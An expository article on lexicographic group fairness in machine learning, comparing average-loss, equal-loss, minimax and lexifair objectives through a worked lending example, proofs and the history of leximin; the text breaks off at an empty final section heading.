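# Lexicographic group fairness (lexifairness): training models for the worst-off groups in order

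## What changes when a model is judged by its loss on each group?

Lexicographic group fairness, or lexifairness, is a standard for machine-learning models that make predictions about several groups of people. It requires the lowest possible error on whichever group the model predicts worst. Among the models that achieve this, it requires the lowest error on the second worst-off group, then on the third, and so on. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) proposed the standard as an extension of minimax fairness, which considers only the worst-off group. The name refers to dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

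Lenders, hospitals and public agencies use predictive models to estimate who will repay a loan, who has a disease or which children may be at risk of harm. Training normally searches for the model with the lowest error over the whole population, but that model can still have a high error rate in a small group. Researchers have proposed several objectives that account for each group's error rate, and they developed lexifairness to address shortcomings in the earlier ones.

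### Losses, groups and models

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. For yes-or-no predictions the simplest choice is the zero-one loss, which equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For quantities, such as the number of bicycles a city will rent out in an hour, researchers often use the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The *group loss* of a model is its average loss over the members of one group. If a screening model misclassifies 12 of 48 young women, its zero-one group loss for young women is 0.25, however well it does on everyone else. In symbols, for a model h and a group k with nₖ members:

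Lₖ(h) = (1/nₖ) × (sum of the losses of h on the members of group k)

A group's loss measures how far a model's predictions are from the recorded outcomes for that group, so lower is better, but any distortion in the records also distorts the loss. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) describes a health algorithm that relied on the cost of care and therefore underestimated illness in Black patients compared with equally sick white patients. Such a model could have a low loss on every group when judged against costs and still direct care to the wrong people.

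Groups may overlap. A woman of 65 belongs to the groups of women, people over 60 and, if the developers track combinations, women over 60. Her loss then enters several group losses, and the population average is no longer the size-weighted mean of the group losses. A model's error on a combination can also differ a lot from its error on a larger group. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) trained models on data from 1,152 patients to screen for obstructive sleep apnea, a breathing disorder. The model that ignored age and sex misclassified 38.1% of the women under 30, while its error over all 475 women works out to about 28%.

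The *model class* is the set of models that training can choose from. If a hospital wants a score that adds up points for each symptom, the class consists of every possible assignment of points to symptoms. "The best model" means the best in the class, and a wider class may contain a model that is better for some or all groups.

A *randomised model* is a probability distribution over models. For each prediction, the operator draws one model from the distribution and uses it. The randomised model's loss on a group is the expected loss of the model drawn. If one model has a loss of 0.1 on some group and another has 0.3, choosing between them with a fair coin gives that group an expected loss of 0.2. By randomising, the operator can therefore achieve any weighted average of the original models' group losses.

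### Average loss

Suppose that a lender can choose among four models, or randomise among them, for a population that consists of three separate groups.

| Model | Group 1 (70% of people) | Group 2 (20%) | Group 3 (10%) | Average loss | Largest group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.115 | 0.40 |
| Q | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.174 | 0.30 |
| R | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.221 | 0.30 |
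| E | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.320 | 0.32 |

The *average-loss objective* minimises the loss over the whole population, so each group's loss is weighted by its size. For P the average is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.115, the lowest of the four, so a lender who follows this objective chooses P. Group 3 then has eight times the loss of group 1. Switching to Q would lower group 3's loss by 0.10, but this reduces the average by only 0.01 because group 3 is a tenth of the population. The switch would also raise the losses of groups 1 and 2 by 0.07 and 0.10, which adds 0.049 and 0.020 to the average. Overall, the average would rise by 0.059, because group 3's loss gets no extra weight for being the highest under P.

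*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) warns that optimising the average alone can conceal errors for a small subgroup. For example, when Suriyakumar and colleagues gave the model in the sleep apnea study access to age and sex, its overall training error fell from 20.4% to 19.4%, but its error rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. The data included only 49 men under 30, so their increase amounts to one or two people, though the researchers saw the same effects on test data. Still, Cornelis and colleagues prove that when groups are small and there are many personal attributes, no test can reliably determine whether such a change helped or harmed a group.

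### One shared model or one for each group

The table shows a trade-off between groups 1 and 3 only because a single model serves both. If the lender could use P for groups 1 and 2 and Q for group 3, the group losses would be 0.05, 0.20 and 0.30. Each group would do at least as well as under any of the four models, and the average would fall to 0.105. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues developed this approach, with a separate classifier for each group, in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (2017).

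With unlimited data, separate models can never do worse than a shared one. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, measure the gain by its effect on the worst-off group:

benefit of splitting = (smallest largest-group loss of a shared model) − (largest group loss when each group has its own best model)

They find that the benefit is greatest when the groups have similar features but those features predict different outcomes in each group. A shared model must then give similar people the same prediction, which will be wrong for one of the groups. In the lender's example the benefit is 0.30 − 0.30 = 0, even though groups 1 and 2 would gain a lot from separate models, because the formula depends only on the largest group loss.

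Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, calculate how much a group's loss increases when it shares a model with other groups. They use the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome, and assume unlimited data and no restriction on the model class. A group's loss is then the loss of its own best predictor plus the average squared distance between that predictor and the shared model. The second term is the increase due to sharing. It is zero if group membership doesn't help predict the outcome once the other features are known. It also shrinks towards zero when group membership can be predicted accurately from the features, because a flexible model can then treat the groups differently without an explicit label.

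Diana and colleagues nevertheless train one model for everybody, for practical reasons. Training separate models is straightforward only when groups do not overlap. A 65-year-old woman belongs to both a sex group and an age group, so it is unclear which model should handle her. Wang and colleagues suggest letting people who belong to two groups choose either model, which is workable for a few groups but awkward for dozens of combinations of race, sex and age.

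The law can also rule out separate models, because whoever runs them must know and use each person's group when making a decision. In American consumer lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, in its official commentary on Regulation B as amended in July 2026, lets credit scoring systems use age if it does not count against elderly applicants, but bars them from using race, sex, religion or any other protected characteristic. Medicine is often more permissive.

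Training a separate model for each group also needs more data than the other options, according to *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), because each model learns only from its group's members. The apnea data contained 48 women under 30. A shared model can use the other 1,104 patients to learn patterns that these women have in common with other groups.

A compromise is to train one model that receives group membership as an input. Martinez and colleagues note that with a rich enough model class, this amounts to training separate models, except that each group can still benefit from the other groups' data. With a simple class, it can make a group much worse off. Suriyakumar and colleagues construct a case with 101 people in which all the young men and old women have a condition and none of the young women or old men do. A linear model with one term for sex and one for age cannot express this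 pattern. The best such model makes 24 errors, compared with 50 for a model without those inputs, but it misclassifies all 24 young women, whom the model without those inputs classified correctly.

### Equal group losses

When one model must serve everyone, a common response to unequal errors is to require equal group losses. In the lender's example, only E meets this requirement. Randomising among the models doesn't provide another option, because P, Q and R all give group 1 a lower loss than group 3, and so does any mixture that includes them. But E has a higher loss than both Q and R for every group. Q and R therefore *Pareto dominate* E, which means that they are at least as good for every group and better for at least one.

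A fair model may have unequal losses, because some groups are harder to predict than others. Suppose a model sees only one test reading, and that in every group 5% of patients with a low reading and 40% of those with a high reading have a disease. The best yes-or-no prediction is "no disease" for both readings, so these percentages are also the error rates. A group in which 90% of patients have a low reading will then have a loss of 0.085, and a group with equal numbers of low and high readings will have a loss of 0.225. The second group's loss cannot be reduced without better information, so the only way to make the losses equal is to make more mistakes in the first group.

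In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) conclude that even the best possible model will generally perform unequally across groups when the data accurately reflect real disparities between them, so equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness. A gap can also come from a fixable fault, such as a model that fits one group badly, and the size of the gap does not show which cause is responsible. Pfohl and colleagues recommend pairing group-by-group evaluation with explicit assumptions about why the groups differ.

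In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use the term *levelling down* for equality that developers reach by making better-off groups worse off. They accept that helping a disadvantaged group may make another group worse off, but they object when the harm does nothing for the disadvantaged group and only closes the gap. In cancer detection, levelling down means doctors miss more cancers in the group for which the model used to work well.

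The problem also occurs in deployed systems. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers ads for opportunities so that the people who saw them would better match the eligible audience. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that the change reduced the disparities the settlement measured, but also raised advertisers' costs and so reduced people's exposure to the ads, an effect that the settlement's measures did nothing to prevent.

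One remedy is to keep the goal of equality and add a floor for each group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a rule that sets this floor at what the group would have without any fairness requirement, which makes levelling down impossible. With P as the baseline, the floor excludes E. It also excludes Q and R, because both raise group 1's loss above 0.05. The floor therefore prevents pointless harm, but it also rules out reducing accuracy for group 1 to help group 3.

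### Minimax fairness

*Minimax fairness* permits that exchange. It minimises the largest group loss:

choose h to minimise the maximum of L₁(h), L₂(h), …, L_K(h), where K is the number of groups

The *minimax value* is the smallest value that any model in the class can reach for its highest group loss. In the example it is 0.30, because no model brings group 3's loss any lower, and randomising does not help. Martinez and colleagues introduced minimax group fairness in classification. They also required that no other model in the class Pareto dominate the chosen one, a condition they call "no unnecessary harm", and restricted the approach to problems with trustworthy outcome records. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) extended it to regression and to overlapping groups. The same objective is also called group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), as in *Maximin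 Relative Improvement* (2026).

A minimax model is at least as good for every group as any model in the same class that has the same loss on every group.

1. The largest group loss of e is c, and no model has a smaller largest group loss than m, so the largest group loss of m is at most c.
2. Each group loss of m is at most its largest one, so Lₖ(m) ≤ c = Lₖ(e) for every group k.

The guarantee is weak in the mathematical sense, because m and e may have identical losses. Martinez and colleagues show that this happens whenever some equal-loss model is not Pareto dominated. That model is then itself minimax, and requiring equal losses harms no group. In all other cases, the requirement leaves at least one group worse off. Once the worst-off group's loss has reached its minimum of 0.30, the losses can be equal only if those of the other groups rise to 0.30 or more.

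The lender could start from Q and spoil enough of group 1's predictions to raise that group's loss from 0.12 to 0.30. All three groups would then have a loss of 0.30, which is lower than their loss under E, but groups 2 and 3 would gain nothing from the change. None of the lender's four models degrades predictions for group 1 alone, so equalizing losses with E raises the loss of all three groups. In real data, Diana and colleagues found one comparison where equality raised errors only for the better-off groups and another where it raised them for every group.

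Minimax fairness does not distinguish between Q and R, a problem the proof does not address. Both have a largest group loss of 0.30, as does every mixture of the two, so they are equally good under the minimax objective. The condition of no unnecessary harm does not separate them either, since Q is better for group 1 and R is better for group 2.

With only two groups and randomised models, two minimax models cannot each have a lower loss than the other on a different group. If both have the same worst-off group, the one with the lower loss on the other group dominates, unless those losses are equal. If their worst-off groups differ, say with losses of (0.30, 0.10) and (0.10, 0.30), choosing between them by coin toss gives both groups an expected loss of 0.20, so neither is minimax. With three groups, both models can be minimax because the third group's loss can set the maximum while one model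 does better on the first group and the other does better on the second.

Diana and colleagues break ties by average loss in *Minimax Group Fairness*. They set a ceiling on every group's loss and look for the model with the lowest average loss under it. With a ceiling of 0.30, the lender chooses Q, whose average loss is 0.174, over R, whose average is 0.221. If the ceiling rises to 0.35, the best choice is an even mixture of P and Q, with group losses of 0.085, 0.25 and 0.35 and an average of 0.1445. By varying the ceiling, the lender can see how much the average loss falls as group 3's loss is allowed to rise.

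Breaking the tie this way brings back average loss as the standard, which minimax fairness had set aside. Q's loss is 0.09 lower than R's for group 1 and 0.08 higher for group 2, so Q would have a slightly lower average even if the groups were equal in size, and group 1's greater size widens the margin. But the average takes no account of who is badly off. Group 2's loss under Q is 0.30, as high as group 3's, and R would reduce it to 0.22 while still leaving group 1 with the lowest loss of the three. In *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, Diana and colleagues ask why concern for the most disadvantaged should end once the error of a single group is fixed. It is unclear why a lower average should justify leaving group 2 at 0.30, given that minimax fairness rejected that justification when group 3 was at 0.40.

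## What exactly does lexifairness require?

Under lexifairness, R is a better model than Q because its second-largest group loss is lower.

### The definition

The definition uses a model's *sorted group losses*, which are its group losses listed from largest to smallest. Write L₍₁₎(h) for the largest group loss of model h, L₍₂₎(h) for the second largest, and so on. The lender's four models have these sorted losses:

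| Model | Largest, L₍₁₎ | Second largest, L₍₂₎ | Third largest, L₍₃₎ |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Q | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| R | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| E | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Diana and colleagues define lexifairness through a series of rounds that narrow down the model class:

1. Start with H₀, the set of all models in the class.
2. Find γ₁, the smallest value of L₍₁₎ among the models in H₀. Let H₁ be the set of models that achieve it.
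3. Find γ₂, the smallest value of L₍₂₎ among the models in H₁. Let H₂ be the set of models in H₁ that achieve it.
4. Continue in the same way up to γ_K and H_K, where K is the number of groups.

In general:

γⱼ = the minimum of L₍ⱼ₎(h) over all h in Hⱼ₋₁

Hⱼ = the set of all h in Hⱼ₋₁ with L₍ⱼ₎(h) = γⱼ

The lexifair models are those in H_K. Since γ₁ is the minimax value, H₁ is the set of minimax models, and every lexifair model is also a minimax model.

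In the lender's case, putting any weight on P or E raises group 3's loss above 0.30, so H₁ consists of Q, R and their mixtures. If the lender uses R with probability t and Q otherwise, the losses are 0.12 + 0.09t for group 1, 0.30 − 0.08t for group 2 and 0.30 for group 3. Group 2's loss is always the second largest, because it never falls below 0.22 and group 1's never rises above 0.21. Group 2's loss is smallest at t = 1, so only R remains after the second round. The values of γ₁, γ₂ and γ₃ are therefore 0.30, 0.22 and 0.21.

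A developer can also stop after fewer rounds. A model satisfies *level-ℓ lexifairness* if L₍ⱼ₎(h) ≤ γⱼ for every j from 1 to ℓ. These conditions hold with equality because a model that meets the first j − 1 of them belongs to Hⱼ₋₁, and no model in that set has a jth-largest loss below γⱼ. Level 1 is minimax fairness, and level K is full lexifairness. With twenty groups, for example, a developer could require level 3 and then choose among the remaining models by average loss.

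Any two models can also be compared directly. The better model is the one with the smaller loss at the first position where their sorted losses differ. Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024) prove in *Lexicographic Optimization* that this comparison selects the same solutions as the rounds. The models left after round j are those whose first j sorted losses match the best list, so the models left after the last round match the whole list.

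The direct comparison also ranks models that are not lexifair. From best to worst, the lender's order is R, Q, E, P. P comes last despite having the lowest average loss, even behind E, which is worse than Q and R for every group. E ranks above P because its largest loss is 0.32 rather than 0.40, and P's much lower losses for groups 1 and 2 cannot make up for that. The first position where two models' sorted losses differ decides the comparison, however small the difference, so exact lexifairness is sensitive to small errors in the losses.

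### Positions and groups

Lexifairness compares positions in the sorted list, and different groups may hold the same position under different models. Suppose the lender finds a fifth model, S, with a loss of 0.24 for group 1, 0.21 for group 2 and 0.30 for group 3. The second worst-off group is group 1 under S and group 2 under R. R still ranks above S because group 2's loss of 0.22 under R is smaller than group 1's loss of 0.24 under S.

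With S available, however, the lender can improve on R by randomising. Using R with probability 3/4 and S with probability 1/4 keeps group 3's loss at 0.30 and gives groups 1 and 2 a loss of 0.2175 each, slightly below R's second-largest loss of 0.22.

Abernethy and colleagues contrast this kind of ordering with methods that fix the order of the objectives in advance. If the lender had ranked group 3 first, group 2 second and group 1 last, S would be the best model because it has the lowest loss for group 2 among the models that keep group 3's loss at 0.30. Lexifairness gives a group priority only while its loss is high, so a developer who wants to prioritize a particular group, perhaps because of past discrimination, would need a fixed order.

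In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (1977), the economists d'Aspremont and Gevers make the same distinction for rules that compare people's welfare. They describe the corresponding rule as the dictatorship of a rank. Given two outcomes, the rule selects the one whose worst-off person fares better, even if a different person is worst off in each. It compares the next rank only if the worst-off fare equally well in both.

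The size of a group doesn't affect its position either. If the losses are error rates, then for every 1,000 applicants, switching from Q to R adds 63 errors in group 1 and removes 16 in group 2. Lexifairness still requires the switch, because each group contributes one number to the list, whether it makes up 70% of the population or 20%. That number is an average, so if the model works badly for one person but well for the rest of their group, that person gets no priority.

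### The trade-off statement

Another way to describe a lexifair model is by what it would cost to improve on it. Henzinger, Peale and colleagues (2022), in *Leximax Approximations and Representative Cohort Selection*, study the same ordering for choosing panels that represent several groups, and they prove an equivalent condition. In terms of losses, it reads:

Let L₍ᵢ₎(h) be the i-th highest group loss of a model h. The model is lexifair if and only if, whenever an alternative h′ has a lower loss at position i, so that L₍ᵢ₎(h′) < L₍ᵢ₎(h), it has a higher loss at some earlier position j < i, so that L₍ⱼ₎(h′) > L₍ⱼ₎(h).

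(The printed formula repeats i in the last comparison, but the proof uses j.) So any alternative that improves one position must worsen a position that is worse off. Compared with R, for example, Q lowers the third-largest loss from 0.21 to 0.12 but raises the second-largest from 0.22 to 0.30. P lowers both of those losses but raises the largest from 0.30 to 0.40. E improves no position.

The proof looks at the first position where the sorted losses of h and h′ differ.

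1. Suppose h is lexifair and h′ has a smaller loss at position i. The lists then differ somewhere. At the first difference, j, the loss of h′ must be larger, since otherwise h′ would rank above h. The lists agree before j and h′ is worse at j, so i must come after j.
2. Now suppose the condition holds for h, and let i be the first position where h′ differs from it. If h′ had the smaller loss there, the condition would require an earlier position where h′ has a larger loss. But the lists agree at all earlier positions, so h′ must have the larger loss at i, and h ranks above it.

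No model in the class Pareto dominates a lexifair one, because a dominating model would have a smaller loss at some position in the sorted order and a larger loss at none. Full lexifairness therefore guarantees that no group is harmed unnecessarily, a requirement that Martinez and colleagues had to add separately to minimax fairness. Lower levels don't guarantee this. For example, two models with sorted losses of (0.30, 0.22, 0.21) and (0.30, 0.22, 0.10) would both pass level 2, even if the second were at least as good for every group.

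### Existence and uniqueness

A lexifair model exists only if every round has a smallest achievable loss. If a class contained models with largest losses of 0.31, 0.301, 0.3001 and so on, but none at 0.30 or below, then for every model there would be a better one. A loss vector lists a model's loss on each named group. Abernethy and colleagues prove that a lexifair model exists when the set of achievable loss vectors is non-empty and *compact*, meaning that it is bounded and contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. Each sorted loss varies continuously with the group losses, so it has a minimum on such a set. The vectors that achieve the minimum form another non-empty compact set, so the same argument applies to the next round.

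This condition always holds for yes-or-no predictions on a fixed dataset. Even an infinite model class can label n people in at most 2ⁿ ways, so it produces only finitely many loss vectors, and their mixtures form a compact set.

All lexifair models have the same sorted losses, γ₁ to γ_K, but may distribute them differently among the groups. Suppose a class contains only two models, with losses of (0.30, 0.25, 0.10) and (0.30, 0.10, 0.25) for groups 1, 2 and 3. If the developer cannot randomise between them, both are lexifair, and the definition does not determine whether group 2 or group 3 should have the lower loss. If the developer can randomise, a coin toss between the models gives groups 2 and 3 an expected loss of 0.175 each. Neither original model is then lexifair, because the coin toss lowers the second-highest loss from 0.25 to 0.175 without raising the highest.

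Abernethy and colleagues prove that this works in general. If the set of loss vectors is compact and also *convex*, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, there is exactly one lexifair loss vector. Randomised models meet the second condition by construction. The proof assumes that two different vectors x and y are both lexifair and shows that their average would be better:

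1. Number the groups from the largest loss to the smallest under x. Where groups have equal losses under x, put the one with the larger loss under y first. Let k be the first group for which x and y differ.
2. Both vectors have the same sorted losses and agree on the groups before k, so from k onwards they contain the same numbers in a different order. The largest of these is xₖ, so yₖ must be smaller than xₖ.
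3. In the average of x and y, the groups before k keep their losses, and group k has a loss below xₖ. Every later group also has a loss below xₖ, because neither vector gives it more than xₖ and the numbering in step 1 ensures that they don't both give it exactly xₖ.
4. The average therefore matches x in the first k − 1 positions and has a smaller loss in position k. It ranks above x, so x was not lexifair after all.

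Henzinger and colleagues regard randomising as a fair way to settle such conflicts, since any single solution would favour one group. They also caution that outcomes can vary widely from one draw to the next, which an expected value does not show. If the operator draws a new model for each person, the error rate in a large group will be close to its expected value. If the operator draws one model and keeps it, one of groups 2 and 3 in the example will have a loss of 0.25 and the other a loss of 0.10, with chance deciding which.

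Randomising is unnecessary for some models. In linear regression with squared loss, averaging the coefficients of two models gives a model whose loss on each group is no higher than the average of theirs. *Maximin Relative Improvement* proves a general version of this for convex losses. Under mild conditions, the set of loss vectors is compact, and randomising adds no Pareto-optimal vectors (those that no other vector dominates). A lexifair vector is always Pareto optimal, so the lexifair vector is the same with or without randomising, and it is unique.

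Even when the lexifair loss vector is unique, several models can have it. As *Maximin Relative Improvement* points out for its own criterion, an objective that depends only on group losses cannot distinguish between models with the same group losses. Two lexifair models could make the same number of errors as each other in every group, but about different people.

Convexity also extends the trade-off statement from positions to named groups. Without it, a group can sometimes gain when only a better-off group loses, as Radunović and Le Boudec (2006) show in *A Unified Framework for Max-Min and Min-Max Fairness with Applications*. If the only possible benefits for two parties are (1, 3) and (3, 1), both outcomes are equally good in the ordering, but moving from the first to the second raises the first party's benefit and lowers that of the party that was better off. This cannot happen on compact,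 convex sets, so with randomised models, lowering one group's loss below its lexifair value always raises the loss of another group that was at least as badly off.

### When lexifairness adds nothing

For two groups, lexifairness is usually the same as minimax fairness with ties broken by average loss. Suppose each member of the population is in exactly one group, group 1's share of the population is p, and the developer may randomise. Let m be the minimax value.

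If every minimax model has a loss of m on both groups, there is nothing left to choose. Otherwise, some minimax model has unequal losses, say m for group 1 and less for group 2. Group 1's loss must then be m under every minimax model, because with two groups and randomising, minimax models cannot have different worst-off groups. For all minimax models, therefore:

average loss = p × m + (1 − p) × L₂

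Because the first term is fixed, the average is lowest when group 2's loss is lowest. That loss is also the second largest, so the same models meet both standards.

The result depends on these assumptions. Suppose a developer must choose, without randomising, between models with group losses of (0.30, 0.10) and (0.12, 0.30), and group 1 makes up 90% of the population. The second model has the lower average loss, 0.138 compared with 0.28. Lexifairness ranks the first model higher because the highest group loss is 0.30 in both models and the first model's other loss is lower, 0.10 compared with 0.12. If some people belong to neither group, the average also includes their losses, so a model that is better for them but worse for group 2 may have the lower average.

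With three or more groups, the standards can differ even when the developer randomises, as they do for Q and R. But having more groups doesn't guarantee this. If all minimax models have the same loss vector, there is no tie to break. If each group has its own model, one group's gain doesn't harm another, and Diana and colleagues note that the resulting set of models is lexifair among all such sets.

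Lexifairness can be a very large improvement over minimax fairness without a tie-break. Suppose the outcomes in one group are as unpredictable as coin tosses and those in all other groups are perfectly predictable. A model that guesses at random for everyone has a loss of 0.5 on every group and satisfies minimax fairness, because nothing can lower the first group's loss. A lexifair model would have a loss of zero on every other group. Breaking ties by average loss would also find that model, since lowering the loss on one predictable group doesn't require raising it on another.

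### Where the ordering comes from

Researchers in other fields used this ordering long before machine learning researchers did. Abernethy and colleagues trace it to Melvin Dresher's 1961 work on game theory and to the nucleolus, a 1969 rule for dividing the gains of cooperation. The ordering became prominent in debates about justice after John Rawls published *A Theory of Justice* in 1971. His difference principle permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged.

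In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) describes a version of this principle that judges a state of affairs by the utility of the worst-off person, then by that of the second worst-off, and so on. Social choice theorists call it *leximin*, short for lexicographic maximin. In *Rawls' influence and counter-influence on Sen*, Gilardone (2011) dates the name to an article Sen published in 1976.

Leximin differs from what Rawls proposed. Sen notes that Rawls measured advantage by primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, instead of utility. Rawls did describe a lexical version of his difference principle for cases where gains to others don't affect the worst-off. But Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, argue that Rawls did not intend the difference principle to mean leximin, although it is usually read that way. They say he gave priority to the total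 or average benefits of a least advantaged group that includes more than the very worst-off individuals. Lexifairness also uses group averages, but the developer chooses the groups by characteristics such as race, sex or age before anyone knows which will be worst off.

Network engineers adopted the ordering to share bandwidth. In an example from Radunović and Le Boudec, two senders each have their own link, with capacities of 7 and 3, and share a third link with a capacity of 8. Both rates rise together until the second sender reaches its limit of 3, and then the first sender's rate rises to 5, which fills the shared link. An equal split would hold the first sender at 3 and leave capacity unused.

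Their server example is closer to lexifairness, because a lower load is better for a server, just as a lower loss is better for a group. Two servers with the same link capacities as before must together deliver at least 7 units to a client. The second can deliver at most 3, so the smallest possible maximum load is 4, and the fair loads are 4 and 3.

Diana and colleagues brought the ordering into machine learning, where losses are harder to determine than the capacity of a network link because a developer has to estimate them from a sample. The sorted losses are also awkward to optimise directly, so the training algorithms work with sums of the largest losses.

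### Leximin and leximax

Researchers use "leximax" for at least three rules. Henzinger and colleagues use it for leximin itself, because the solution is lexicographically maximal. *Fair Core Imputations for the Assignment Game* (2024), which concerns the division of profits, uses it for minimising the largest value, then the second largest, and so on. D'Aspremont and Gevers use it for a rule that puts the best-off first.

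| Source | Name | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| Sen | leximin | Raises the smallest benefit, then the second smallest |
| Henzinger and colleagues | leximax | Raises the smallest benefit, then the second smallest |
| *Fair Core Imputations for the Assignment Game* | leximax | Lowers the largest amount, then the second largest |
| d'Aspremont and Gevers | leximax | Raises the largest benefit, then the second largest |

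Lexifairness is leximin with a lower loss counted as a greater benefit. If the lender's losses are error rates, R has accuracies of 0.79, 0.78 and 0.70 for the three groups, and raising the lowest accuracy is the same as lowering the largest loss. Lexifairness is also leximax, if leximax means lowering the largest amount first. But d'Aspremont and Gevers use "leximax" for a different rule, under which the lender would choose P because its accuracy of 0.95 for group 1 is the highest of any model for any group.

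## Why add up the largest group losses?

Training a lexifair model by minimising the sorted losses one at a time, as in the definition, is difficult because two models can each meet a cap on the second-largest loss while a mixture of them exceeds it. Diana and colleagues give an example with two groups and two models, whose losses are (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). Both models have a second-largest loss of 0. But if the developer tosses a fair coin to choose between them, each group has an expected loss of 0.25, so the second-largest loss is also 0.25.

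So the cap is not a *convex* constraint. A constraint is convex if every weighted average of models that meet it also meets it. A cap on the largest loss is convex because if neither of two models has a loss above 0.30 on any group, no weighted average of them does either.

### Why convexity matters for training

Many training algorithms start from some model and make small changes that reduce a loss. If the loss and the constraints are convex, a model that no small change can improve is the best one available. This does not hold for the second-largest group loss. Suppose the two models have losses of (0.5, 0.1) and (0, 0.5) for two groups, so their second-largest losses are 0.1 and 0. As the developer shifts weight from the first model to the second, the second-largest loss rises from 0.1 to about 0.28 before falling to 0. An algorithm that starts near the first model and accepts only small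 changes that reduce this loss will stop at 0.1.

A solver can handle a single sorted loss exactly, but this takes a lot of computation. *Telecommunications network design and max-min optimization problem* (Ogryczak, Pióro and Tomaszewski, 2005) gives a formula for sharing network capacity that also works for losses if the signs are reversed. To find the jth-largest loss, the solver exempts up to j − 1 groups and takes the largest loss among the rest. The result is lowest when the j − 1 worst-off groups are exempt. Each exemption is a yes-or-no decision, so the solver must search through combinations of exemptions as well as possible models. For the tenth-largest of 20 losses, there are 167,960 ways to choose nine exemptions. Minimax fairness avoids this problem because finding the largest loss requires no exemptions.

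### Top-j sums

Diana and colleagues replace single sorted losses with sums. The *top-j sum* of a model is the sum of its j largest group losses:

Tⱼ(h) = L₍₁₎(h) + L₍₂₎(h) + … + L₍ⱼ₎(h)

The sum of the j largest group losses is also the largest total for any set of j groups, because swapping one of the j worst-off groups for a better-off one cannot raise the total. *On max-k-sums* (2016) gives both descriptions, and the second makes it easy to show that the sum is convex. Suppose the developer uses model g with probability w and model h otherwise.

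1. For any particular set of j groups, the mixture's total loss is w times the total under g plus (1 − w) times the total under h.
2. The total under g is at most Tⱼ(g), and the total under h is at most Tⱼ(h).
3. The mixture's total is therefore at most w × Tⱼ(g) + (1 − w) × Tⱼ(h). This holds for every set of j groups, including the one with the largest total.

If g and h both have a top-j sum of at most c, so does the mixture. The same argument works when we average the coefficients of two linear regressions with squared loss, except that the total in step 1 is at most the weighted average.

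The second-largest loss equals T₂ − T₁, and a difference between two convex quantities need not be convex. In the example with losses of (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), both models have T₁ = T₂ = 0.5. The coin toss lowers T₁ to 0.25 but leaves T₂ at 0.5, so the second-largest loss rises from 0 to 0.25.

### Why the sums give the same order

Comparing models by T₁, then T₂, then T₃ gives the same ranking as comparing their sorted losses. Suppose the sorted losses of two models first differ at position i. Their top sums are then equal up to position i − 1, and at position i the sums differ by exactly as much as the sorted losses do. The model with the smaller loss at that position therefore also has the smaller sum. The argument also works in reverse, because each sorted loss is the difference between two successive sums:

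L₍ⱼ₎(h) = Tⱼ(h) − Tⱼ₋₁(h), with T₀(h) = 0

Ogryczak and colleagues stated this equivalence for benefits 16 years before Diana and colleagues used it for losses. It does not require a convex model class. The lender's models have these sums:

| Model | T₁ | T₂ | T₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Q | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| R | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| E | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

Q and R tie on T₁, and R ranks ahead of Q because it has the lower T₂. R's total of 0.73 is higher than P's or Q's, but the total would matter only if T₁ and T₂ were both tied. The full order is again R, Q, E, P.

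### The same models survive each round

Diana and colleagues use the sums to define *convex lexifairness*. Their definition allows some slack in each round, but without slack it works as follows:

1. Start with F₀, the set of all models in the class.
2. In round j, find the smallest value of Tⱼ among the models in Fⱼ₋₁. Let Fⱼ be the set of models that achieve it.

Their Claim 3 is that Fⱼ equals Hⱼ, the set of models that remain after j rounds of minimising the sorted losses one at a time. The proof is by induction. F₀ and H₀ both contain every model, and F₁ equals H₁ because the top-1 sum is the largest loss. The inductive hypothesis is that Fⱼ₋₁ equals Hⱼ₋₁.

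1. Every model in this set has the same first j − 1 sorted losses, γ₁ to γⱼ₋₁, and therefore the same top-(j − 1) sum.
2. For each of these models, Tⱼ(h) = (γ₁ + … + γⱼ₋₁) + L₍ⱼ₎(h). The part in brackets is a constant.
3. The models with the smallest Tⱼ are therefore exactly those with the smallest L₍ⱼ₎, so Fⱼ equals Hⱼ.

For the lender's models that remain after the first round (Q, R and their mixtures), T₂ is always 0.30 more than the second-largest loss, so R minimises both. The minimum sums in the three rounds are 0.30, 0.52 and 0.73. The first sum and the two successive increases are the lexifair losses, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.21.

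Step 2 also shows that the non-convexity disappears when the losses are minimized in order. A cap on the second-largest loss is not convex over the whole class, but among minimax models that loss is T₂ minus a constant. In the example with losses of (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), the fair coin toss is the only minimax model, so there are no two different minimax models to mix.

The original definition of lexifairness therefore describes a convex set of models, as long as the model class is convex and each round is solved exactly. Constraining the sums makes this convexity easy to see, and the constraints stay convex even if an earlier round was solved slightly inexactly.

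### Why one sum is not enough

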